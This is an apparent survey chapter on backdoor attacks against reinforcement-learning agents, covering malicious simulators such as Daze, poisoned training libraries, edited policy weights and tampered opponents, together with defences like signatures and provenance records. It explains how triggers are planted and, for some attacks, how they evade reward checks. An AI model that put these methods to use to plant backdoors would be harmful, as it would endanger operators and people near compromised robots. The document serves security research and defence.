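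In the main experiment, the learner chose among five options for 500 steps. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Each figure for a learner under attack comes from an attacker trained against that learner.

| Learner | Regret under attack | Regret without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without that training | 59.4 | 11.5 |
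| UCB | 88.1 | 16.0 |
| Corruption-robust version of UCB | 82.5 | 15.8 |

The corruption-robust version of UCB discards the highest and lowest rewards for each option before averaging. This helped only slightly here, but it beat the adversarially trained transformer when the changes were random, with a regret of 31.8 against 38.7.

The transformer's advantage largely disappeared when the attackers could adapt to its past behaviour. A version trained only on non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 88.1 against an adaptive attacker. Training on adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Adversarial training also helped under attack in a small grid world and a simple 3D environment, with some loss of performance when there was no attack.

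Sasnauskas and colleagues do not prove a limit on what an untested attacker could do, and their attackers tried only to lower the reward, not to impose a target policy. Training also requires someone to supply the correct action for each practice task. When the researchers replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best choice, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

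## A malicious simulator that plants a backdoor in a robot

Until 2026, the main RL backdoors required an attacker who could change rewards. In February 2026, Rathbun and colleagues showed that a simulator's developer can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing any reward. They then ran the backdoored policies on physical robots.

### Backdoors that rely on false rewards

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) presented the first backdoor attack on deep RL (RL that uses neural networks). The victims were agents learning to play Atari games. The attacker stamped a small patch into the corner of some game frames and, at those steps, set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to plant the backdoor. In Breakout, a backdoored agent that kept seeing the patch lost a life after 24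 steps on average, while a clean agent shown the same patch lasted 723.

In TrojDRL, an outsourced trainer could change the agent's states, rewards and actions during training, while a tampered training environment could change only the states and rewards. Agents trained in the tampered environment still failed almost as fast, after 26 steps. TrojDRL thus studied a hostile training environment before Daze, the 2026 attack, but TrojDRL's environment also supplied the rewards.

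In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues proved that fixed false rewards can be too small to outweigh later rewards in some tasks. Fixed false rewards can also make a longer route look better because the agent collects more of them along the way, which spoils its ordinary behaviour. The SleeperNets attack instead calculates each false reward from the return that followed. At a triggered step, the attacker starts with 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it didn't, then subtracts the discounted return from the rest of the run. The result replaces the original reward.

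Suppose the delivery robot is at an occupied junction, the target action is "go", and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting normally earns −1 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 later. The attacker changes the −1 to −9, so waiting is worth 0 in total. Going normally earns −100 because it causes a crash, which ends the run. The attacker changes that reward to 1, so "go" is now worth 1 more than "wait". The attacker also adjusts the reward for the previous step so that reaching a triggered state looks neither better nor worse than usual.

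SleeperNets had a 100% success rate in six simulated tasks, including driving and bitcoin trading, and the backdoored agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. But the attacker needs control of the victim's training process. Rathbun and colleagues conceded that this looks like a strong assumption but argued that server breaches are common, citing 5,175 in a 2024 Verizon report. This is weak support because a breach that exposes data does not necessarily let an intruder rewrite training records during a run.

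Large false rewards are also easy to detect. True rewards in the Atari game Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values from about −5 to +6. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* notes that a simple check for impossible values would catch both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which can erase the false part. With false rewards confined to the normal range, SleeperNets succeeded 55.6% of the time on Q\*bert and never on Frogger.

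Their own attack, Q-Incept, stays within the normal range by also editing the record of actions. The attacker looks for steps where the agent chose well, adds the trigger to the stored state and replaces the stored action with the target action. If the robot waited at an occupied junction and later crossed safely, the edited record would show that it saw a sticker, drove forward and came to no harm. Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time in five of seven tasks, 93% in a simulated network-defence task and 62% in a motorway-merging task. Without the false actions, its success rate in the network task stayed below 5%.

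The table compares the access these attacks need with the access Daze needs.

| Attack | Where the attacker is | What the attacker changes | Access to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Between the learner and its environment | States and rewards; in one version, actions too | Write |
| SleeperNets | On the training machine | Stored states and rewards | Read and write |
| Q-Incept | On the training machine | Stored states, actions and rewards | Read and write |
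| Daze | Inside the simulator | Returned states, and the actions the simulator carries out | None |

Others now share Vyas's objection to such privileged attackers. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2026 paper on backdoors that spread through third-party opponents and teammates, calls the usual access to the victim's parameters, rewards or observations unrealistic. Rathbun and colleagues made a similar criticism of their own earlier attacks when they introduced Daze. But *Angel or Demon* (2026), which appeared three months after Daze, still states that planting a backdoor requires the ability to alter both the state and the reward.

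### How Daze works

The developer of a robotics simulator such as MuJoCo or PyBullet never sees the rewards, so they don't know whether a customer is training a robot to walk, carry drinks or cross a road. The attack therefore needs a penalty that works for almost any task. Rathbun and colleagues used random actions as the penalty, because almost every robot does worse when its moves are random.

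Daze is a layer of code wrapped around a benign simulator. On most steps, it passes the learner's action to the simulator and returns the true next state. On a small share of steps, such as 1%, it adds the trigger to the returned state and then compares the learner's next action with the target action.

If the two match, the wrapper skips the physics for one step and returns the same state without the trigger, and the learner chooses again. If they differ, the wrapper discards the learner's action and sends the simulator random actions for several steps. During this "daze", the returned states carry a second mark, such as visual noise. The operator's reward code works correctly throughout. Random actions tend to put the robot in bad situations, and the code gives those situations low rewards.

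Suppose a state is worth 10 if the robot acts well from there and 4 if its actions are random. The trigger appears in this state, and the target action is "go". A robot that chooses "go" gets the state back without the trigger and can still earn 10. A robot that chooses anything else can expect 4. If the robot obeys with probability p, the triggered state is worth

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

This is largest when p = 1, so training makes the robot more obedient. (Strictly, obeying costs the one skipped step. If that step earns no reward and the discount factor is 0.99, obeying is worth 9.9.)

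When the robot responds to a trigger with "go" during training, the wrapper doesn't carry out the action, so the robot never crashes as a result. The attacker therefore doesn't have to make crashing rewarding. On a real road there is no wrapper, so the robot responds to the trigger by driving into the junction.

In games with a few separate actions, any wrong action brought a daze of eight random steps in the main experiments. For continuous commands, such as motor settings between −1 and 1, the daze gets longer as the command gets further from the target. If the target is −1, sending −0.5 brings four random steps and sending +1 brings 16. The learner does better even if it moves only part of the way towards the target, which makes the target easier to find by trial and error.

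### What the theorems prove

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about any policy that is optimal in the training problem the tampered simulator creates. First, the policy takes the target action in every triggered state or, for continuous commands, an action within a set distance of the target. Second, the policy is also optimal for the operator's original task whenever the trigger is absent.

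The second result follows almost directly from the first. A fully obedient robot never enters a daze, so all its remaining experience comes from the honest simulator. The operator and the attacker therefore want the learning algorithm to find the same policy, so choosing a better algorithm does not help the operator.

Both theorems assume that an optimal policy never chooses actions at random. In the proof, a policy is "reasonable" if, in every state, its value is higher than the average Q-value of the available actions. The sensible policy for the delivery robot meets this condition. At an occupied junction its value is 8, while "wait" and "go" average (8 − 100)/2 = −46. At a clear junction its value is 10 and the average is 9.

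The assumption fails where several actions are equally good, such as taking either of two routes of the same length. Choosing between them at random doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot would not learn to obey from a single random action. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such a task, as long as the robot may later reach a state where random actions do reduce its reward. That seems right for most robots, which rarely go many steps without a chance to make a mistake.

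The theorems describe optimal policies, which real training only approximates. The theorems also cover a slightly different version of Daze, in which each daze ends at random and obeying takes no extra step. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether an ordinary training run finds the backdoor.

### Results in simulation

The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. They used four Atari games and three MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated robots run, hop or reach for a point. In MuJoCo, the target action set every motor command to −1, which makes the running and hopping robots fall over or stop. An action counted as a success if every command was within 0.2 of the target. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

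| Task | Steps with the trigger | Dazed steps | Attack success rate | Benign return | Return after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
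| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The nominal poisoning rate doesn't count the dazed steps, so Daze altered about 3% of the steps in Half-Cheetah, not 1%. Benign return was about 6% lower than after clean training in Half-Cheetah and Pacman, but the difference was close to the normal variation between runs in Half-Cheetah and well within it in Pacman. In four of the seven tasks, the backdoored agents did better than clean ones. The researchers suggest that occasional random actions may make a policy more robust, as some legitimate training methods do. An operator comparing returns would have little reason to suspect any of these agents.

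The MuJoCo trigger was an artificial flag, an extra number added to the state, which is probably easier to learn than a pattern in a camera image. The Atari trigger was more realistic, a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. The researchers also do not report how often clean agents take the target actions. This omission matters most in Breakout, where the target action was to do nothing, which is harmless much of the time.

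Daze did far better in MuJoCo than two attacks that could change rewards. TrojDRL succeeded 20% to 66% of the time and SleeperNets less than 8%. Both were designed for discrete actions, and the Daze researchers adapted them to continuous commands, so a better adaptation might narrow the gap. In the Atari games, the attacks that could change rewards succeeded 88% to 100% of the time.

Daze also worked against other learning algorithms. Against TD3, which trains a network to estimate Q-values for continuous commands, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in all three MuJoCo tasks. Against DQN, an older method for discrete actions, it succeeded 96.5% of the time on Q\*bert but only 74.1% on Breakout. Tripling the share of triggered steps in Breakout to 1% raised success to 90.1%.

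In Hopper, the length of the daze mattered more than the number of triggers. With dazes an eighth of the usual length, the shortest setting, the attack's success rate was only 25% to 40%. A short daze barely reduces the reward the robot can expect later. If the state in the earlier example were still worth 9.5 after a brief daze, obeying would gain only 0.5, a difference the robot could easily miss in noisy training. With dazes twice the usual length, the success rate reached 95% with the trigger on only 0.25% of steps. Raising that share to 2% made the attack less reliable in most settings.

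### The crossing and the waiter

Rathbun and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describe the hardware tests as the first in which an RL backdoor transferred to real robots. The claim is specific to RL. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an earlier physical demonstration, TrojanRobot, which hid the backdoor in a vision-language model that a robot used for perception. *StepTrigger* (2026) studies legged robots that use such models for planning, where a bad decision can cause a collision.

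Rathbun and colleagues ran the crossing test with two Turtlebot2s, which are small, wheeled research robots. The trained robot approached a junction from the south while the second robot came from the east. The second robot stopped for a random time, then either drove across or turned right. The trained robot earned 200 points for reaching the far side and lost 100 for a collision. It also lost 5 points for every step it spent in the junction before the second robot had cleared it. The backdoor's target action was full speed ahead on both wheels.

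In the waiter test, a Fetch robot had to carry a red ball balanced on a plate to a table three metres away. The target action was to accelerate while turning sharply left. Both robots relied on a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling.

The researchers trained both policies in PyBullet, in simulated rooms that closely matched the real ones. They surrounded the real test areas with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. They also varied the position, size and depth values of the plus shape in the simulator, so that the policy would respond to more than one exact image.

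In simulation, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time at the crossing and 93.2% in the waiter task. Benign return, also measured in simulation, was 5% below clean training at the crossing and 11% below it in the waiter task. The evidence from physical robots consists of videos and of speed measurements from two runs of each task.

In the videos, the backdoored Turtlebot waits for the other robot and crosses safely when the foam shape is absent. With the shape in view, it begins to stop, then drives on and hits the other robot. The speed measurements also show the triggered robot accelerating and hardly ever turning. The Fetch robot drives forward with or without the trigger, but when the shape is present it turns almost exclusively left, hits a wall and drops the ball.

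This is good evidence that a backdoor learned entirely in a simulator can survive the move to a real camera and real motors. It does not show how often backdoors survive that move, from what distance the trigger works, or whether the backdoor would work in a cluttered room. The researchers tested each backdoored policy with and without the foam. They describe no test of a clean policy facing the same shape, which would have been a useful control.

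### Triggers when other sensors stay honest

Many robots combine a camera with other sensors. A printed pattern changes the camera image but not the readings of a laser scanner, which differ every time the robot approaches. The policy therefore never receives quite the same input twice, even with an identical pattern. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a TurtleBot3, another small research robot, which had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

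Their attack trains the policy on many versions of the patch instead of one. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates images, produces the designs. The training program then varies their size, brightness and contrast and sometimes covers part of the patch. It adds patches only at the 5% of steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative, where the action turned out much better or worse than the policy expected. Those steps influence learning the most.

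This study measured success on the physical robot, which the Daze tests did not. With a policy trained by PPO, the robot carried out the attacker's behaviour in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. With TRPO, a related algorithm, the attack succeeded 76.3% of the time.

| Version of the attack, with PPO | Success on the real robot | Goal reached without the trigger |
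|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch design | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| No variation in size, lighting or cover | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| Patches at random steps | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| Patches at 15% of steps instead of 5% | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Older attacks did much worse on the same robot at the same poisoning rate. SleeperNets succeeded 21.3% of the time and TrojDRL 34.5%, so attacks that work almost perfectly in a simulator can often fail on a physical robot. Huang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran, which makes small differences hard to interpret, but the drop from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single patch design is large enough to support their main point.

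The attack needs more access than the paper's threat model allows. Under that model, the attacker can only add patches to a small share of the training images and cannot change the reward. But after each ordinary update, the published procedure also adjusts the policy network directly, so that when the patch is present, the network's commands move closer to the target commands. Someone who runs the training could do this, but someone who only supplies images could not. The study therefore provides evidence about physical triggers but little about what a simulator developer can achieve.

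A malicious simulator could use part of the method, since it can show the learner many versions of a trigger alongside normally varying laser readings. Neither study tests that combination. Daze's robots used only a depth camera, so its simulator did not have to handle a second, unaltered sensor.

### Hiding the attack in ordinary randomness

Daze's random actions and altered images may be hard to notice because robot simulators often include similar disturbances on purpose. In domain randomisation, the developer varies the lighting, textures, physics and sensor noise, and sometimes the robot's actions, so that the policy learns to cope with conditions the simulator does not reproduce exactly.

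This gives the attacker a plausible excuse for almost everything Daze does. Rathbun and colleagues found that bright objects made their real depth camera return zeros over part of the image. A developer could present a trigger as an imitation of that fault, the marks on dazed states as random noise, and the random actions as training for unreliable motors. Large projects may also run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, too many for anyone to watch.

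Checking the rewards does not help either. The range check that exposes TrojDRL and SleeperNets would not detect Daze, because every reward is correct for the state the simulator returned.

Ordinary action noise does not depend on what the learner has just chosen, whereas Daze's random actions follow only when the learner has seen the trigger and chosen something other than the target action. An operator could search the logs for this pattern, but would have to consider every combination of visual disturbance and target action. Rathbun and colleagues expect this to be difficult without many false alarms, and leave the method to future work.

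Of the 2 million steps in a Hopper run, about 20,000 carry the trigger and 6,000 are dazed. The dazed steps generally become rarer as the robot learns to obey, so an operator who inspects only the end of training would find fewer of them.

### Can the operator trust the simulator?

As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose source code is public or written by the operator. Because the attack depends on the learner's action, a reviewer can look for code that compares an action with a fixed value and then decides whether to carry it out. Randomisation code has little reason to do this. A careful attacker could disguise the comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that code analysis is not infallible.

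Public code protects the operator only if someone has reviewed it and the installed program was built from that same code. A developer could publish clean code but distribute a tampered program. An operator who builds the simulator from the reviewed code avoids this risk but has to repeat the review for each update.

Writing a simulator in-house removes the outside developer, but it is expensive, and the simulator may still use someone else's physics engine. The crossing and waiter environments, for example, were custom-built on PyBullet. If an attacker had tampered with PyBullet, a team that built its own environment on it could still have been exposed to the attack.

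An operator could also replay some recorded states and actions in a second, independent simulator and compare the next states. Physics engines that haven't been tampered with give slightly different results, but a skipped step or a random action should often produce a larger difference. Randomisation would have to be off for a fair comparison, and an attacker could make Daze run only when randomisation is on. Rathbun and colleagues did not test this kind of comparison.

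Methods that search a finished policy for triggers, or filter its inputs, often need clean data as a baseline, and the operator cannot rely on a tampered simulator to provide it. The operator could collect that data on the real robot, but the simulator was meant to avoid the need for that. Further training on the real robot may not remove the backdoor, because the trigger would normally be absent and the policy would not learn to ignore it.

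Code inspection offers even less protection when the simulator is a neural network, because the backdoor is in the network's parameters rather than its code. Some robots choose their actions using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In *TrojanWorld* (2026), the attacker trains and releases a world model that makes the victim's unchanged decision module choose a target action when a trigger appears. The attacker needs to know how the decision module works. The attack is designed to keep influencing decisions for a while after the trigger has gone.

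## Tampered opponents, software components and ready-made policies

Besides simulators, operators may download other people's agents to use as practice opponents, software to run the training, and policies that are already trained. Each gives its supplier a different way to plant a backdoor, and a defense that works for one can fail for another.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

A learner in a competitive game needs an opponent, and downloading one is quicker than training one. *Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) shows how a downloaded opponent can plant a backdoor in the learner. The attack, called the Supply-Chain Backdoor, needs no access to the learner's observations, rewards or parameters. The opponent sees the game from its own side and makes only legal moves.

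The trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, and the backdoor is a sequence of moves that the victim makes in response. In the main experiments, the opponent triggered the backdoor by doing nothing for four steps, and the victim's response was usually to do nothing for four steps as well. The opponent's brief pause looks harmless, but the victim can lose points by standing still for that long.

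The opponent combines two policies with a detector. One policy plays to win. The other loses as fast as it can, whatever the victim does. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it runs into the nearest wall. The detector is a small neural network that infers the victim's last move from changes on the screen, such as the movement of a paddle. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. A simple program switches the opponent between four states:

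1. **Winning.** The opponent plays to win. At each step, there is a small chance that it starts the trigger.
2. **Triggering.** It makes the trigger moves.
3. **Observing.** It plays to win again while the detector checks the victim's response. One wrong move returns it to the winning state, while a complete backdoor sequence moves it on to rewarding.
4. **Rewarding.** It plays to lose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then returns to winning.

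Suppose that the victim loses one point on average by standing still and the opponent then gives away three. After the trigger, standing still earns the victim two points more than playing on, so an untampered learning algorithm will reinforce it. Once the victim is in use, any opponent that knows the trigger can exploit the habit without giving points back. The researchers also trained a network to choose the most damaging moments to use the trigger.

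### How well it worked

The researchers tested the attack on two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each with two kinds of network. The convolutional network received only the last ten frames of the game, while the LSTM also kept a memory of earlier ones. The table gives the PPO results for an opponent with a 3% chance of starting a trigger.

| Game | Victim's network | Attack success rate | Return without triggers | Return with triggers on 10% of steps | Return with triggers on 30% of steps |
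|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

With DQN, success ranged from 31% to 87%. The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90% and a fall in return of more than 80%, are its best results. Only one of the twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network exceeded 90% success. Returns fell by more than 80% in three combinations, and only when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. The LSTM was more vulnerable in every case, probably because its memory helped it connect its response with a later reward.

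The 3% figure also understates how much of the training the attacker influences. In the published algorithm, 3% is the chance of starting a trigger at each step of ordinary play. Each trigger lasts four steps, so trigger moves could make up about a tenth of the opponent's play, and the deliberate losing adds to the attacker's influence.

The attack is sometimes hard to hide. In Pong, the convolutional victim's return without triggers was 15.3, compared with 18.9 after clean training. In Surround, even a 1% chance of starting a trigger lengthened the average training game from 1,241 to 1,837 steps. The researchers argue that an operator would still find such figures plausible, not knowing what a clean run should look like. That is reasonable if the operator trains against this opponent alone, but training against a second, unrelated opponent as well would provide a comparison.

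Repeated moves were easier to teach than mixed ones. In one Pong test, the victim learned to respond to a trigger by moving down three times with 67.3% success, but "down, up, down" with only 24.1%. These figures may vary a lot between training runs, since the paper lists the same trigger and response at 67.3% in one table and 39.7% in another.

The method also works between teammates. Instead of giving a reward, the malicious teammate plays badly to penalize the victim for failing to respond to the trigger. This attack succeeded 41.7% of the time in a four-player version of Pong. The competitive attack succeeded 78.0% of the time in a pushing game with continuous movements, but the victim's return without triggers fell from −24.4 to −42.7, which an operator would be much more likely to notice.

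### What another agent's behaviour can and cannot teach

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues had already studied when an attacker can steer a learner just by controlling another agent in its environment, in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their attacker wants the learner to adopt a complete target policy, not a response to a trigger. The attacker chooses one rule for the other agent's behaviour, and the learner then finds its best response.

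Their smallest example is a single-round game. The other agent chooses a or b, and the learner chooses a, chooses b or does nothing. The learner earns 1 for matching the other agent, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing. The attacker wants it to do nothing. If the other agent chooses a with probability p, the learner earns p on average from a and 1 − p from b. The better of these is at least 0.5, and exactly 0.5 when p is 0.5. The attack is therefore possible only if r is at least 0.5 plus the margin by which the attacker wants doing nothing to beat the other actions. If r is 0.3, the attack fails however the other agent plays, whereas an attacker who could change rewards would raise r.

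The Supply-Chain Backdoor can induce a wider range of responses because it can reward them in later rounds. Suppose the same game has many rounds and the other agent normally chooses at random. If the learner does nothing after a trigger, the other agent rewards it by predictably choosing a in the next round. With r = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing and then matching is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Trying to match in both rounds is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The learner therefore does better by doing nothing after the trigger, a response the attacker could not have induced in the single-round game.

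Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in longer tasks, deciding whether any behaviour by the other agent can force a given target policy is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works for every task. This does not guarantee that any particular learner is safe, because an attacker needs to solve only one task, and some are easy. If the other agent affects the learner's rewards but not the next state, and the target policy keeps visiting every state, a linear program finds the behaviour that gives the target policy the largest margin. The attack is possible if that margin is at least as large as the attacker requires.

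Their search methods also found workable attacks in small navigation, stock-control and pushing tasks. In the navigation and stock-control tasks, the target policy was harder to force when the attacker controlled only part of the other agent's behaviour.

### Limiting the use of outside agents

The Melbourne researchers tested one defence, continued training of the victim against normal opponents. After 128,000 extra steps in Surround, the attack success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and frequent triggers still cut the return from 9.4 to 3.1. Normal opponents probably make the trigger moves too rarely for this training to remove the victim's learned response to them.

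An operator can avoid this attack by training only against agents it made itself, such as earlier copies of the learner, because the attack depends on an outside agent. However, the operator then loses the variety that outside opponents provide. Using the outside agent in fewer games is a weaker precaution. Judging by the results of Mohammadi and colleagues, it should make imposing a whole policy harder, but a backdoor may need very little exposure. In Pong, cutting the chance of starting a trigger from 3% to 1% reduced the attack's success rate against the convolutional victim only from 34.4% to 33.4%.

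The operator could also have its own agents make odd sequences of moves during training and then keep playing to win. Standing still after a pause would then usually earn the learner nothing. Nobody has tested this defense, and it would work only if those sequences included the attacker's trigger.

For now, refusing to run the supplier's code would also block the attack. The malicious opponent needs a program to switch between its policies and track how much reward it has given away, which an ordinary network file cannot do. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future versions might remove or hide the program. A network with its own memory might be able to learn the same switching.

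Searching the finished policy for triggers has some experimental support. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searched for sequences of opponent moves that made a victim fail. It found a working trigger in 94.6% of trials in one simulated-robot contest and 99.7% in another, and none in clean agents. However, the backdoors in those contests came from an older attack that assumes control of the victim's training, so the search still needs to be tested against the Supply-Chain Backdoor.

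### A training library that poisons its own data

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents TrojanentRL, an attack that replaces the rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores data for the learning algorithm. Operators often take this component from a public library and seldom read or change it, because small changes can spoil training.

When the malicious buffer detects a trigger, a white pixel in the corner of the image, it alters the data so that the attacker's target action appears to earn more reward. It leaves other steps unchanged. In the experiments, it poisoned 16,000 to 20,000 of 80 million steps, or 0.020% to 0.025%.

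Vyas and colleagues say that this attack requires much less access than attacks such as TrojDRL and SleeperNets. The attacker can get in more easily, as a malicious simulator developer can, but once the buffer is running, it can read and rewrite the training data, much like an intruder on the training machine. As evidence that the attack is feasible, they cite real attacks on software libraries, including a malicious package that replaced one of PyTorch's dependencies. None of their examples planted a backdoor in an RL policy.

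Retraining is the usual remedy for a backdoor. The operator discards the old weights and trains a new network on clean data, which doesn't teach it to respond to the trigger. With TrojanentRL, the buffer that poisoned the original data also poisons the new data. The new policy will still learn the backdoor even if the operator collects fresh experience, changes the network's design and starts from random weights.

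Vyas and colleagues argue for this conclusion but report no experiment in which they retrained a victim. The argument is convincing, but it assumes that the operator keeps using the infected library. Retraining from scratch with clean software should work. Retraining only part of a system can similarly fail if the part that is kept contains the backdoor. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the victim trains a new reward predictor and a new policy on top of a supplied world model that contains the backdoor.

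### Editing a finished policy

The second attack in the same paper, InfrectroRL, needs no training. The attacker takes a finished policy, changes some of its weights and uploads it again, perhaps under a name that resembles the original. Changing the weights takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training or test data.

The attacker first chooses one neuron in the network's first layer and zeroes its connections to all pixels outside a small patch of the image. The attacker then sets each pixel in the patch to the value that activates the neuron most, which is the highest allowed value where the connection's weight is positive and the lowest where it is not. Finally, the attacker adjusts the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that almost nothing except this pattern activates it.

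Suppose the patch has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and their weights are 5 and −5. The strongest pattern is 1 and 0, which gives 5. With a bias of −4.9, the neuron outputs 0.1 when the trigger is present. If the first pixel is 0.98 instead of 1, the neuron outputs 0. The attacker then picks one neuron in each later layer to pass on and amplify the signal. If two layers each multiply it by 100, the 0.1 becomes 1,000, which is enough to outweigh the network's normal action scores and select the target action.

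Such a sharp threshold keeps the backdoor from activating in ordinary scenes, but it could also make the trigger unreliable on a real robot, where camera noise changes pixel values. A looser threshold would tolerate more noise, but ordinary images would be more likely to activate the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues tested the attack only in Atari games, where the trigger can be exact.

They ran both attacks in six games, with 150 test episodes. In the table, "performance kept" compares a backdoored agent with a clean one when no trigger is present, and "return lost" is the fall in return when the trigger appears.

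| Game | TrojanentRL: performance kept | TrojanentRL: success | TrojanentRL: return lost | InfrectroRL: performance kept | InfrectroRL: success | InfrectroRL: return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 29.9% | 40.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Q\*bert | 89.5% | 31.3% | 70.9% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 23.5% | 77.9% | 100% | 100% | 73.4% |
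| Seaquest | 75.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 87.3% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 100% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 75.6% |

InfrectroRL was much more reliable, which makes sense because it builds the response directly into the network instead of relying on training to produce it. TrojanentRL's success rates were close to TrojDRL's in all six games, including the three where both did poorly. Both new attacks sometimes noticeably reduced ordinary performance. An operator who knew how well a clean Seaquest agent should play might notice a loss of 24%.

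InfrectroRL causes a performance loss because the neurons it takes over no longer do their original job. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on this loss, but only for a simple network with one hidden layer. They leave convolutional networks, which are common in image-based tasks, to future work.

The researchers also tested two defences, SHINE and BIRD, which try to find a backdoor and remove it by further training. Both restored the performance of agents attacked with TrojDRL, but not of agents edited with InfrectroRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the TrojDRL agents scored 20.9 after SHINE and 20.0 after BIRD, while the InfrectroRL agents scored −20.4 and −19.9. Training a new policy from scratch would remove the edited weights, but the operator downloaded a finished policy to avoid that training. In language models, Lai and colleagues found that further training with untampered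 RL can strengthen a backdoor already present in the starting model.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

An operator can easily detect an altered weights file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, with the hash of the original. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. The operator has to get the original's hash from a trusted source, because an attacker who uploads an edited policy under a similar name can publish a matching hash beside it.

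A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. With Sigstore, a system for signing software, the publisher proves its identity through an existing account, signs the file's hash and records the signature in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. The operator can then check that the expected publisher signed the file. This should stop InfrectroRL when the attacker edits an honest developer's policy, but it cannot help if the developer planted the backdoor before signing.

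A third party can also tamper with a model while converting it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined language models that third parties had compressed to run on ordinary computers. A signature on the original doesn't show that the compressed copy is faithful to it, and a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy too. Anyone could check a copy by repeating the conversion and comparing the files, but none of the 198 popular repositories studied included enough information to do so. After working out the missing settings for four repositories, the researchers exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files. An operator who downloads a converted RL policy would face the same difficulty.

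The signature also has to cover more than the weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of language-model applications by altering only the scripts and settings files around the model. A practice opponent is vulnerable in the same way, because the program that switches between winning and losing is separate from its networks. If the original developer was honest, signing the complete package would reveal that someone had added such a program later.

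For a rollout buffer, the operator needs to know which source code produced the installed library. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, provides for a record of who built a package, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of its dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An operator could use this record to detect a package built from something other than the public code, but someone still has to review that code, as with a simulator. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that neither SLSA nor Sigstore records which download site supplied a package, so an operator worried about substitute packages should pin the site as well as the version.

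Vyas and colleagues call for integrity checks and provenance tracking but did not test either against their attacks. The case for these controls therefore rests on how hashes and signatures work, not on experiments with RL systems.

A buffer should also be easier to test than a simulator, because it should return the same states, actions and rewards that were put into it. The operator could keep a separate copy of the data and compare it with what the buffer returns. The comparison would have to cover many steps, because at a poisoning rate of 0.025%, a random sample of 1,000 steps would miss the tampering 78% of the time, while a sample of 20,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. The checking program should run separately from the training library, since malicious code in the same program could also alter the copy.

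## Language models trained on automatically graded tasks: poisoned task sets and poisoned starting models

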